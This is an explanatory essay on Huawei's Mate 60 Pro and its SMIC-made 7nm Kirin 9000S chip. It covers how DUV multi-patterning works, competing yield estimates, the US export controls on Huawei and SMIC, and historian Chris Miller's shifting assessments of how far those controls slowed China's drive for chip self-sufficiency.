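# Chris Miller on Huawei's Mate 60 Pro and China's drive to make its own chips

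## What was inside the Mate 60 Pro, and how was its chip made without EUV machines?

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, put the Mate 60 Pro smartphone on sale on 29 August 2023 without a launch event or advance advertising. It cost 6,999 yuan, a little under $1,000, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Mate 60’s Kirin 9000s* (2023). Huawei's specifications mentioned satellite calls but not how powerful the processor was, and buyers posted speed tests that suggested the phone had 5G, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). This was a surprise because since 2019 the United States had used export controls, government rules that ban sales of listed goods and technology to foreign buyers or require a licence for them, to keep Huawei from getting the chips a 5G phone needs. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary whose department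 runs those controls, was visiting China when the phone went on sale.

Within days TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to learn how they were made, had a phone in its Ottawa laboratory. Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon, had designed the processor, the Kirin 9000S. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, or maker of chips to other companies' designs, had manufactured it. The die, the single piece of silicon that holds the circuit, measured 107 square millimetres. Its gates, fins and lowest wiring were finer than those of SMIC's 14nm process and coarser than anything TechInsights had seen at 5nm. The analysts concluded that SMIC had used its second-generation 7nm process, which it calls N+2.

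"7nm" is the name of a process node, a generation of chip manufacturing. A smaller number means denser transistors, but as WikiChip explains, the label is commercial and doesn't match any dimension on the chip. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made Huawei's previous flagship processor, the Kirin 9000, on a 5nm process. The Mate 60 Pro's 7nm chip was therefore a generation behind its predecessor, and it drew attention because of who manufactured it.

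Chris Miller is a historian at Tufts University and a fellow at the think tank American Enterprise Institute. The year before the phone's release, he published *Chip War*, a history of how states and companies have fought to control semiconductors. He saw the phone as real progress that came about when he would have expected, given SMIC's usual lag behind TSMC. Judging that view requires knowing what the US government had blocked and how a factory prints a 7nm chip with older machines.

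### The controls up to October 2022

Lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. Its most advanced form, extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), needs a machine that only ASML of the Netherlands sells. SMIC reportedly ordered one in April 2018, according to Silicon UK's *US ‘Pressured’ Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*, and the Dutch government at first licensed the export. US officials lobbied against the sale from late 2018 to mid-2019, the trade publication eeNews Europe wrote. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* says White House staff shared a classified intelligence report with the Dutch prime minister. The licence ran out on 30 June 2019 and the Dutch did not renew it. ASML had not shipped any EUV machines to China, according to the Institute for European Policymaking's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important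 Bargaining Chip*.

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, along with 68 other companies, most of them its own affiliates. From then on, anyone supplying Huawei with goods, software or technology subject to US export regulations needed a licence, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* (2019). But Huawei could still design its own chips and pay TSMC to manufacture them on American tools. In May 2020 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended the controls to certain foreign-made items whose makers knew they were bound for Huawei. A broader rule followed in August, and TSMC stopped production for Huawei in September. The controls severely damaged Huawei's phone business. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International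 Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts Huawei's phone sales at 240 million in 2019. Early in 2023 the company was hoping to sell 30 million.

The Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, on looser terms. By default, it would refuse licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below. Hardly any tool fits that description, because most of the machines used to make 14nm chips can also make 7nm chips. Industry sources told CSIS that the overlap sometimes exceeds 90 percent. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the department approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion.

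The rules of 7 October 2022 were far broader. They covered the whole of China, set the threshold for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 16nm or 14nm, and barred Americans without a licence from helping to produce chips beyond that threshold. But Japan's matching controls took effect only in July 2023, and the Dutch ones in September, after the phone had gone on sale. According to CSIS, SMIC already owned nearly all the equipment it needed for 7nm because it had been selling 14nm chips since 2019.

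### Printing lines finer than the light allows

A chip factory builds a processor layer by layer. For each patterned layer, it coats the silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects light onto it through a patterned plate called a mask, develops the image and etches the pattern into the material underneath. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number of lithography layers in SMIC's 7nm process at more than 60. Deposition, etching and other work between exposures bring the total to hundreds of steps.

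How fine a pattern one exposure can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is roughly the width of one line. The numerical aperture describes how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ stands for everything else in the process. Engineers try to lower it, but ASML gives its physical limit as 0.25.

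The most advanced form of deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV), immersion DUV, uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm and a layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With a demanding but achievable k₁ of 0.28, the resolution is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 40 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, an immersion machine, has a rated resolution of 40 nm, or 38 nm with a special form of illumination. ITRS's *Lithography* (2011), an industry roadmap, also put the limit of a single exposure at 40 nm. Pitch is twice the resolution, so one DUV exposure can print lines about 80 nm apart, or somewhat closer if the factory pushes the process hard.

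EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The mirrors that focus it have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, which offsets some of the advantage of the shorter wavelength, but the same k₁ still gives a half-pitch of 11.5 nm. ASML rates its NXE:3600D machine more cautiously, at a half-pitch of 13 nm, or a pitch of 26 nm.

TSMC's original 7nm process shows what making the chip requires. The figures are from WikiChip. Fins are the thin ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current.

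| Layer | Pitch | Patterning under DUV |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | 30 nm | Quadruple |
| Gates | 57 nm | Double |
| Five finest wiring layers | 40 nm | Double |
| Next five wiring layers | 76 nm | Single exposure |
| Top wiring layers | 124 nm and above | Single exposure |

SMIC's N+2 process is much the same. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured a later SMIC process and gave its dimensions as percentage changes from N+2. Working back from those percentages gives a pitch of 40 to 44 nm for N+2's finest wiring, about half the smallest pitch a single DUV exposure can print.

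The way round this is multi-patterning, which means building one fine pattern from several exposures or processing steps. One version splits the pattern between two masks and prints the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first. For the densest layers chipmakers prefer a method called self-aligned double patterning:

1. Print lines 80 nm apart, which one exposure can manage, and etch them into a temporary layer.
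2. Deposit a thin film over everything, so that it covers the tops and both sides of each line.
3. Etch straight down until the film survives only on the sides.
4. Remove the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line stood, 40 nm apart.
5. Transfer that pattern into the layer below, and use further exposures to cut the long lines into the pieces the circuit needs.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 halves the pitch again, to 20 nm. This is called quadruple patterning, and it is how the fins in the table reach 30 nm.

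### What the extra steps cost

In theory, a single EUV exposure can produce every pitch in that table, but chipmakers use EUV selectively. Another industry roadmap, IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), projects that it will work alongside multi-patterning rather than replace it. EUV still saves a good deal of work. TSMC eliminated eight mask layers when it moved from its first 7nm process to a version with EUV, according to Dan Hutcheson's *Huawei Strikes Back* (2023). An EUV machine costs two to three times as much as an immersion machine, but Hutcheson thinks its main benefit is manufacturing economics, more than resolution.

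The first drawback of making chips without EUV is the extra machine time. Patel and colleagues conservatively assumed that an immersion machine prints 165 wafer layers an hour and that each SMIC wafer needs 60 layers. Fifteen machines running nonstop would finish about 30,000 wafers a month. If SMIC could cut this to 50 layers per wafer, the machines would finish nearly 36,000.

The extra patterning steps also lower yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Successive patterns have to line up within a couple of nanometres, and each added step is another chance for a misalignment or a stray particle to ruin the chip. In a hypothetical process with 30 extra steps, if 99 percent of chips survive each step, about 74 percent survive all of them (0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times). If 99.9 percent survive each step, 97 percent survive all 30. Such small differences in reliability come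 largely from practice, which fits CSIS's judgement that SMIC in 2021 was short of operating skill for complex 7nm chips and not necessarily short of machines.

### The precedents

TSMC and Intel had already made 7nm-class chips without EUV. TSMC began mass production at 7nm in April 2018 using only DUV, and didn't bring in EUV until 2019, on four layers of a later variant. Dick James, in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, blames the ban on EUV sales for the belief among journalists and politicians that 7nm is impossible without EUV. He writes that DUV is "perfectly capable" of the job, though production takes longer and yields are probably lower.

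SMIC had already been selling 7nm chips for at least a year. In July 2022 TechInsights, the firm behind the Huawei teardown, reported in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that a Bitcoin-mining machine contained a 7nm chip made by SMIC. The customer, MinerVa, dated its production to July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. Some specialists doubted that the process should be called 7nm, since several of its pitches were no finer than those of TSMC's 10nm. Scotten Jones (2022) weighed the arguments in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* and concluded that it should, because clever layout had brought the density to 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the first 7nm processes at TSMC and Samsung. He also thought a second-generation version would be a reasonable goal for SMIC in 2023, and N+2 appeared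 that year.

The step from the mining chip to a phone processor was still large. The mining chip covered 19.3 square millimetres and lacked the dense on-chip memory that a phone processor needs. The Kirin 9000S was more than five times that size and had both the memory and a 5G modem on the same die.

Describing the chip as "made in China" also needs some qualification. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment in a 7nm factory. Industry officials thought HiSilicon had most likely designed the chip with pirated American software. Ahmad and Wagner instead treat the Kirin 9000S as a sign that Huawei already had its own working design tools.

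### How many of the chips worked?

Neither Huawei nor SMIC published a yield figure, and outside estimates from 2023 vary widely. The most favourable came from Patel and colleagues, who had heard from sources in China that SMIC's defect density was about 0.14 (the conventional unit is defects per square centimetre). They also cited indirect evidence. The transistors and wiring looked clean in published cross-sections, and phones tested by Chinese users varied little from one to the next. A factory with poor yield tends to let through chips that vary more. They called a circulating estimate of 10 percent "nonsense", but acknowledged that their own case was not conclusive.

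Unnamed industry sources told CSIS that SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that are usable, was roughly 50 percent; TSMC's had reached 76 percent in early 7nm production in 2017. Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics suggested that SMIC's yield might be 40 percent or less, against more than 90 percent for competitors, according to Defense One's *Size isn’t everything*. Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch wrote in CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* that the yield could be as low as 15 percent, but gave no source.

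A simple model makes these comparable. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the defect density and A is the area of the die, here 1.07 square centimetres. The last column assumes 550 chips per wafer and a price of $10,000 per wafer, both from CSIS's first study.

| Estimate | Yield | Implied defects per cm² | Price per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | about 86% | 0.14 | $21 |
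| CSIS, industry sources | about 50% | 0.65 | $36 |
| Zhang, in Defense One | 40% or less | 0.86 or more | $45 or more |
| Schleich and Reinsch, at CSIS | as low as 15% | 1.8 | $121 |

The top two rows may be closer than they look. Defect density counts only dies ruined by flaws. Some working dies also fail their speed or power tests, and Patel and colleagues said they could not see that loss. A yield figure passed on by industry sources may include both kinds of loss. Even the $121 in the last column is near the $110 that one Tokyo research firm estimated Apple was paying TSMC for each 4nm chip in 2022. SMIC's true cost per wafer was probably higher than the assumed price, but a poor yield would not by itself have kept the chip out of a phone selling for nearly $1,000.

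A low yield would have limited how many phones Huawei could build. On 19 September 2023 Raimondo said the US government had "no evidence" that China could make 7nm chips at scale. CSIS's figures allow a rough check. One industry source estimated that SMIC made 35,000 14nm and 7nm wafers a month in total, about a third of them 7nm. Huawei's sales projections implied some 20 million phones with the new chip in 2023. At a 50 percent yield, SMIC would need about six months to make 20 million chips. At 15 percent it would need 21 months, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's plans unless SMIC had far more 7nm capacity than the source believed.

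## What did Miller think the phone showed about export controls?

In the months before the phone appeared, Miller expected American export controls to slow China's most advanced chipmaking, and he was wary of extending them much further. He said so in an email interview with the economics blogger Noah Smith, published on Noahpinion as *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*. The interview seems to date from mid-2023, because Smith asked about China's recent ban on some sales by the American memory maker Micron, which Beijing announced in May, and about Micron's new spending on a factory in China, which followed in June.

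Miller thought the government would have to keep updating the controls, because Chinese buyers would keep setting up shell companies to get round them. But he said he would be "cautious about major new expansions" for now. He thought the existing controls would probably delay China at the cutting edge, but that controls on older technology were less likely to work, since Chinese firms could already replace more of the American tools at that level. He also thought the US had reached a "sweet spot" because the controls were probably slowing China down while Chinese companies still spent billions of dollars a year on American chips, which helped fund the American industry.

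Miller told Smith that electronics was the only major Chinese industry that had so far escaped heavy pressure to buy Chinese products. He wondered whether Beijing would start pushing companies to use domestic chips even when those chips were worse. He thought China's own chip market was more important to watch in the short term than the race in manufacturing technology.

### The *Financial Times* article

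In a September 2023 *Financial Times* article, *What the Most 'Chinese' Smartphone yet Tells us About Politics*, Miller wrote that the chip industry was divided over what the phone meant. One view was that SMIC had only reproduced a process that TSMC was already running at high volume in 2018. SMIC usually introduces a new process about five years after TSMC, so by that measure its 7nm chip had come "right on schedule".

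Miller argued that the phone, though built to escape export controls, could lead to tighter ones by changing what American chip companies lobbied for. It went on sale amid reports that Chinese government offices and state-owned companies were discouraging their staff from buying iPhones. That July, the heads of American chip companies had gone to Washington to argue against new restrictions because they had a lot of business in China to protect. If Chinese products took that business away, the companies would have no reason to keep opposing restrictions. They might even start to ask why Western suppliers were still selling chipmaking tools and chemicals to their Chinese competitors.

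Miller had told Smith that the controls would delay China at the cutting edge, and the phone gave him no reason to drop that view. But it did threaten the sweet spot he had described, which depended on Chinese customers continuing to buy American chips.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Apple had gained 35 to 45 million iPhone sales from the earlier ban on Huawei, and that it could lose more than $20 billion in annual revenue if Huawei recovered. They put the possible loss to the phone-chip designers Qualcomm and MediaTek at up to $7.6 billion.

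Miller's argument fits the chip designers better than the foreign toolmakers, who had more reason than before to lobby for access to China. A Chinese drive to replace foreign chips means more orders for them, at least until Chinese toolmakers catch up. CSIS cites Chinese customs data showing that imports of chipmaking tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan.

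### Is SMIC really five years behind?

The answer depends on which chips one compares. The table lists SMIC's milestones alongside the dates when TSMC began volume production of a comparable process.

| SMIC chip | Comparable TSMC process | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chip, 7nm, July 2021 | 7nm, April 2018 | 3¼ years |
| Kirin 9000S (Mate 60 Pro), 7nm, August 2023 | 7nm, April 2018 | 5⅓ years |
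| Kirin 9020 (Mate 70), 7nm, late 2024 | 7nm, April 2018 | over 6½ years |
| Kirin 9030 (Mate 80), improved 7nm, late 2025 | 6nm, late 2020 | about 5 years |

Miller was comparing high-volume production, so the Mate 60 Pro is a fairer comparison than a small, simple mining chip. Still, the mining chip suggests that SMIC's engineers were catching up before its factories were. TechInsights found that SMIC had gone from 14nm to 7nm in two years, faster than TSMC or Samsung, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s top chip maker SMIC achieves 7-nm tech breakthrough*. That pace is hard to reconcile with a constant lag.

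Huawei was rumoured in 2024 to be moving to a 5nm chip, but TechInsights opened the new Mate 70 Pro Plus and found another 7nm processor from SMIC, Fortune (2024) reported. Miller called the discovery a "great data point" in an interview that December, published as Agrawal (2024), *How Trump’s Return Will Impact the Chip Wars*. He said SMIC was five or six years behind TSMC because it was using a process that TSMC had pioneered around 2018, though that date implies a gap closer to seven years. He gave the same estimate in July 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025), which summarises an interview rather than transcribing it. His estimate had not changed since 2023, although the gap, measured his way, had grown by more than a year.

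The gap narrowed again with SMIC's next process, N+3. Ahmad and Wagner measured it at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly denser than TSMC's 6nm process, which uses EUV. On density alone, that returns the gap to roughly Miller's five years. But SMIC needs more patterning steps than TSMC to reach that density, and Ahmad and Wagner judge its process less mature and more expensive.

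Other people have given very different estimates of how far China lags in chipmaking. KrASIA's *China's chip capabilities just three years behind TSMC, teardown shows* reported a three-year lag, based on a Japanese teardown that compared a Huawei processor SMIC made in 2024 with one TSMC had made for a 2021 phone. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* reported that Wu Cheng-wen, a Taiwanese government official, told legislators the gap was probably more than ten years, because TSMC was moving to 2nm while its Chinese rival could barely make 7nm chips.

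Miller's conversion of years into computing power is less reliable than his count of the years. He told Agrawal that the capability of chips doubles about every two years, so a company six years behind is "three doublings" behind, which is a factor of eight. But Taiwan News, reporting on the same interview, said he had taken the phone apart himself and estimated that the Huawei chip had about a third of TSMC's computing power. *Foreign Policy*'s condensed transcript contains neither detail. TechInsights did the teardown, and "a third" may be a garbled version of "three doublings".

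Huawei's next chip measured closer to a third of its rivals' speed than to an eighth. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, the graphics processors in the newest rival phones were 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as the one in the Kirin 9030, and the main core of Apple's M5 was 2.7 times as fast as Huawei's best core. The gap in power efficiency was wider. One of Apple's low-power cores did 20 percent more work on 1 watt than Huawei's best core did on 4.5 watts, which is more than five times as much work per watt. Part of each gap comes from chip design rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

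### What would SMIC have done without the controls?

Even an exact figure for the lag would not settle whether the controls had worked. SMIC may need about five years to copy a TSMC process, in which case the controls had made little difference by 2023. Or it may have been catching up, and the controls preserved a gap that would otherwise have shrunk. Either way, a 7nm phone chip would be expected at about the time one appeared. Deciding between these explanations requires an estimate of what SMIC would have achieved without the controls.

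Miller offered such an estimate in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025). He starts from the claim that SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the US had not pressed the Dutch government to block the sale. The evidence for this is good. It includes the reports of SMIC's order and the Dutch licence. Industry sources also told CSIS that ASML was "poised to ship" EUV machines to China, and that SMIC planned to work with European laboratories, including the research centre IMEC, to develop a process that used the machines.

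He then supposes that SMIC would have bought many more machines and that the Chinese state would have spent more to help it. This is conjecture, though it fits how both have behaved. CSIS puts government support for chip self-sufficiency at more than $100 billion, and SMIC bought older machines eagerly while it could. But the supply of machines would have limited its purchases. Miller had told Smith that the world produced dozens of the most advanced lithography machines each year, and SMIC would have had to compete for them with TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

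Miller's boldest conclusion is that SMIC would have become second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips, far ahead of Samsung and Intel. Those two companies were free to buy EUV machines, but Intel still fell behind TSMC in manufacturing, as Miller acknowledged in the Smith interview. SMIC would have needed years of practice as well as equipment. Miller doesn't explain why it would have learned faster than Samsung or Intel, beyond citing state support.

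Miller asks how far China would have got without export controls, but the answer also depends on which controls are removed. Before the controls, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and, according to Ahmad and Wagner, the only customer for its first EUV process. Without any controls, Huawei could have kept buying from TSMC, and SMIC would have lacked the demanding customer that it later relied on to develop its 7nm process. Miller's outcome is more plausible if the US had let SMIC have EUV machines but still kept Huawei from buying from TSMC.

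He adds that Western companies would have invested less, because they would have expected SMIC to drive prices down. He had told Agrawal that Western firms were already holding back investment in older types of chip, for which China can freely buy the tools.

The 2025 essay suggests that SMIC was on schedule, while the 2023 article says the controls had slowed it "significantly." The two are compatible if the controls mainly reduced the number of chips China could make. The five-year lag describes when a process first appears, while the essay is mostly about how many chips SMIC could have made. As evidence of actual output, Miller cites congressional testimony by Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as Commerce Secretary, that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

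### The case that the controls had failed

Hogan (2023) wrote in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China’s Chip Progress* that the phone caused something close to panic in Washington, where many concluded that the effort to hold back China's chip industry wasn't working. Patel and colleagues had already put "US Sanctions Have Failed" in the title of their analysis. They argued that the lithography restrictions were meaningless at 7nm, because China could still import the model of immersion machine that TSMC had used to make more than 100,000 7nm wafers a month. They also accused SMIC of buying other tools for a 28nm factory and diverting them to 7nm. One industry source told CSIS that the diversion of materials and spare parts was "rampant", but others said the rumours about whole machines were entirely false.

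Patel and colleagues also forecast that Huawei and SMIC would make a true 5nm chip in 2025 or 2026 if the rules didn't change. They estimated that doing without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Since lithography is only about 30 percent of the cost of a 5nm process, the total would rise by only about 20 percent, before any loss of yield. They wanted the US and its allies to restrict immersion machines, servicing, light-sensitive chemicals, masks and most other kinds of tools. Miller had been cautious about such a major expansion of the controls.

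The two sides roughly agreed about the facts in 2023. Patel and colleagues put SMIC "at worst only a handful years behind TSMC", which is consistent with Miller's estimate of five years. They disagreed about how to judge the controls. SemiAnalysis judged them against the government's stated aim of limiting China's ability to make the most advanced chips, and by that standard a 7nm phone chip showed that they had failed. In his 2025 essay, Miller judges them against what SMIC could have done with EUV. The two verdicts can both be right, since the ban on EUV machines held but the October 2022 rules on other tools had large gaps.

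The 5nm forecast has been less accurate so far. Patel and colleagues had described a 5nm process as having more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, but SMIC's best process in June 2026 had 113 million. Ahmad, who co-wrote the 2023 analysis, concluded with Wagner that China was still advancing but not closing the gap with TSMC, Intel and Samsung.

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS study, took a position between the two. He thought the gap between China and the rest of the world had shrunk. The October 2022 rules were supposed to push Chinese factories back to technology older than 14nm by depriving them of spare parts and servicing, but SMIC had moved forward instead. Still, he said that controls that fall short of their goals aren't necessarily useless.

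Miller could answer that the gap looks constant when counted in generations. In 2019 SMIC was making 14nm chips and TSMC 7nm, with 10nm in between. In 2023 SMIC was making 7nm chips and TSMC 3nm, with 5nm in between. Allen's chronology also makes the phone a weaker test of the October 2022 rules, because SMIC had been developing the process since at least early 2020. The phone is better evidence about the earlier, looser controls.

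Raimondo's public position changed repeatedly. Two weeks after saying there was no evidence of production at scale, she told senators that reports of the chip were "incredibly disturbing" and that she needed "different tools" to enforce the controls (Lim, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone*, 2023). In December she promised the "strongest action possible" (Xie, *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue*, 2023). By April 2024 she was presenting the chip's lag behind the leading edge as proof that the controls were working (Bloomberg, *Raimondo Says Huawei’s Chip Breakthrough Is Years Behind US Tech*, 2024). That inference has the same weakness as the lag argument, because SMIC was already years behind TSMC before the US restricted either SMIC or Huawei.

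Her point about scale was stronger in 2023, when outsiders could only guess at SMIC's yield and capacity. It now has little force for phones. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) describes the Kirin 9030 as a production-quality chip and accepts that China can make such processors at scale with DUV machines. TechInsights expects much lower yields on the far larger dies that AI data centres use.

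## Does Miller think China can become self-sufficient in chipmaking?

Miller is much more doubtful about China's prospects in the most advanced chips than in older types. In November 2025 he was warning that the West had overlooked China's strength in older chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's legacy chip dominance poses 'severe' threat, warns author of 'Chip War'*. In McKinsey's *Author Chris Miller on the global influence of semiconductors*, he said that most governments only want enough capacity of their own to get through a disruption, while China was spending heavily on full self-sufficiency with "still no clear pathway to achieve it".

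### The Big Fund

Much of the state's money has gone through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The finance ministry, the state-owned China Development Bank and several large state companies created it in 2014. South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* describes it as in effect a state venture capital fund. The fund backs companies across the supply chain, from design to final assembly, and its managers often join their boards.

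The fund raised 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) in 2014, 204.1 billion ($28.7 billion) in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in May 2024, as Lim (2024) reported in *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development*. The third round was about as large as the first two combined. Lim counts the partly state-owned SMIC and the memory maker YMTC as the fund's most prominent successes.

Miller discussed the fund in *Xi's strategy in the US-China chip war*, a Washington Examiner article he wrote around the time *Chip War* came out. He noted that its investors included China Tobacco, the state cigarette company, and that some analysts had nevertheless praised it as a "venture capital" model. He thought making a cigarette company pay for chips was about as far from Silicon Valley's methods as possible. He considered the government's aim of cutting the imported share of China's chips from 85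 percent in 2015 to 30 percent by 2025 revolutionary, but wrote that if any country could change trade flows that much, China could. In the Noahpinion interview, he also said China was repeating Japan's 1980s mistake of pursuing market share instead of profit.

Other analysts have focused on waste and corruption. In 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities opened investigations into the fund's former president and several other executives. Prosecutors brought bribery charges in March 2024 against the chief executive of the company that managed its investments. Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, told the South China Morning Post that companies that relied on state funding had come to expect "an endless supply of money". Still, the Chinese chip industry's annual sales more than tripled between 2014 and 2021, to over 1 trillion yuan.

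### Did the controls create the drive for self-sufficiency?

Miller disputes the common criticism that the export controls backfired because cutting China off from American technology forced it to develop its own. He told Smith that this "gets the chronology backward". Xi Jinping, China's leader, had called for less dependence on the US since at least 2014, and his government was already spending billions of dollars a year on that goal.

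The dates support Miller. In 2015 Xi said that core technologies would become harder to get from abroad, since "the master may starve if he teaches the last trick to his pupil". In 2016 he told an audience that included Huawei's founder to "assault the fortifications" of core technology. Both statements came before the current phase of American controls, which Miller dates to 2018, when US officials began pressing the Dutch over EUV machines.

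Miller also considered a subtler argument, that China's earlier policies had been failing and the controls would improve them. He hadn't seen anyone explain why that would happen. Beijing already knew how dependent it was, and chip funding didn't seem to have risen. His point about funding looks weaker now, because about a year later the Big Fund's third round was 69 percent larger than its second. The second round had also been much larger than the first, though, so some growth was likely even without the controls. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that the controls made China commit more to programmes it already subsidised heavily. It agrees with Miller that the programmes came before the controls, but disagrees with him about whether the controls made them grow.

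A harder objection for Miller is that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese products. Beijing had wanted them to, but many preferred better foreign products, and the controls took that choice away. Linghao Bao of the research firm Trivium China told Lim that the controls had made Chinese companies "more willing to seek domestic alternatives".

*Backfire*, an October 2025 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this case in detail for Huawei. In 2019 American companies accounted for about a third of Huawei's expenses and 33 of its 92 main suppliers. After the controls, Huawei filled most of the gap with its own products or other Chinese technology. Huawei claims to have replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards. ITIF estimates that American firms lost at least $33 billion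 in sales between 2021 and 2024. The estimate assumes that Huawei still spent 15 percent of its operating costs on American suppliers in those years, because the true figure isn't public.

Some of ITIF's evidence supports Miller. Huawei had been preparing for a cutoff since 2012, when a US congressional report called it a security risk. It more than tripled its research spending between 2013 and 2020, and launched an investment arm for Chinese chip start-ups shortly before the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. Huawei has also recovered least where it needs advanced chips. Its share of the world telecoms equipment market rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent in 2024, but HiSilicon's share of smartphone processors fell from 16 percent in 2020 to zero in 2022, and had recovered to only 4 percent by early 2025.

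Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases support the objection better than Huawei's example does. Domestic toolmakers won 35 percent of those purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The increase came soon after the October 2022 controls. Government pressure explains part of it, since Beijing had set a target of 30 percent, but Beijing had wanted for years to see factories buy more domestic tools, with less success.

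Miller's reply therefore answers the claim that the controls created China's goal, but not the claim that they gave Chinese suppliers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. He had allowed for something like this when he told Smith that the controls might have changed relations between Chinese firms and the government, though nobody had explained how. But Miller thought willing customers could not make up for the lost machines and expertise.

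### Why Miller expects slow progress

In a July 2025 interview summarised by TBPN Digest, Miller put Chinese toolmakers about ten years behind ASML, Applied Materials of the US and Tokyo Electron of Japan, roughly twice the lag he gave for SMIC. SMIC can lag less because its most advanced factories run mostly on foreign machines.

He also thought China's chip industry lacked the competition that had helped the country in solar panels and electric cars, where hundreds of firms fought for customers. Chip factories cost so much that the state has backed a few large companies, and SMIC is as dominant in China as it was a decade ago. This reason seems weaker than the others, because TSMC leads the world with few serious rivals and ASML has none in EUV.

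In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies complained of the opposite problem, calling the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asking for consolidation. Tom's Hardware reports that the Big Fund's third round is now shifting towards lithography and chip-design software.

Miller's last reason is that chipmaking knowledge is spread over many people. A company can't acquire it by hiring a few top engineers, because a factory missing even a tenth of the necessary knowledge produces chips that don't work. TSMC needed hundreds of Taiwanese engineers to start its Arizona factory, which used a process two generations old. Recruiting so many engineers is slow and expensive, but Miller attributes much of SMIC's progress to those it recruited from Western, Taiwanese and Singaporean firms.

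### The reliability of an EUV machine

Miller told Smith that copying ASML's EUV machine would be easier than inventing it, which took ASML three decades, but still enormously difficult. The hardest part would be getting hundreds of thousands of components to work at the same time. If each one broke down once a year, he said, the machine would basically never run.

If a machine has 100,000 parts and each fails once a year, a part fails every 5.3 minutes on average. For the machine to break down only once a week, each part would have to last about 1,900 years on average.

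This exaggerates the problem, because many parts hardly ever fail, engineers replace others before they wear out, and some faults don't stop the machine. But the same logic holds for larger units. TRUMPF, the German company that makes the laser for ASML's EUV machines, says the laser is available more than 99 percent of the time. If a machine needs ten such units to work and their faults are independent, it can run about 90 percent of the time when each unit is available 99 percent of the time, but only about 35 percent of the time when each is available 90 percent of the time.

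A prototype can therefore produce the right light, and even print a good pattern, and still be years from useful production. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, much of the knowledge needed for reliable performance comes from decades of testing, debugging and production failures at ASML and its suppliers. Former ASML engineers can take some of that knowledge to China, but their new employers would still have to build a similar network of suppliers.

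### SMIC's progress since the Mate 60 Pro

Some commentators have called N+3, the process SMIC used for the Kirin 9030, 5nm. Adam Ereli, a former US ambassador, wrote in RealClearMarkets in February 2026 that TechInsights had found a 5nm chip rivalling Samsung's. He concluded that the controls had been futile.

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) calls N+3 a "scaled evolution" of SMIC's 7nm-class technology and says it is "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Both companies have sold 5nm chips for years.

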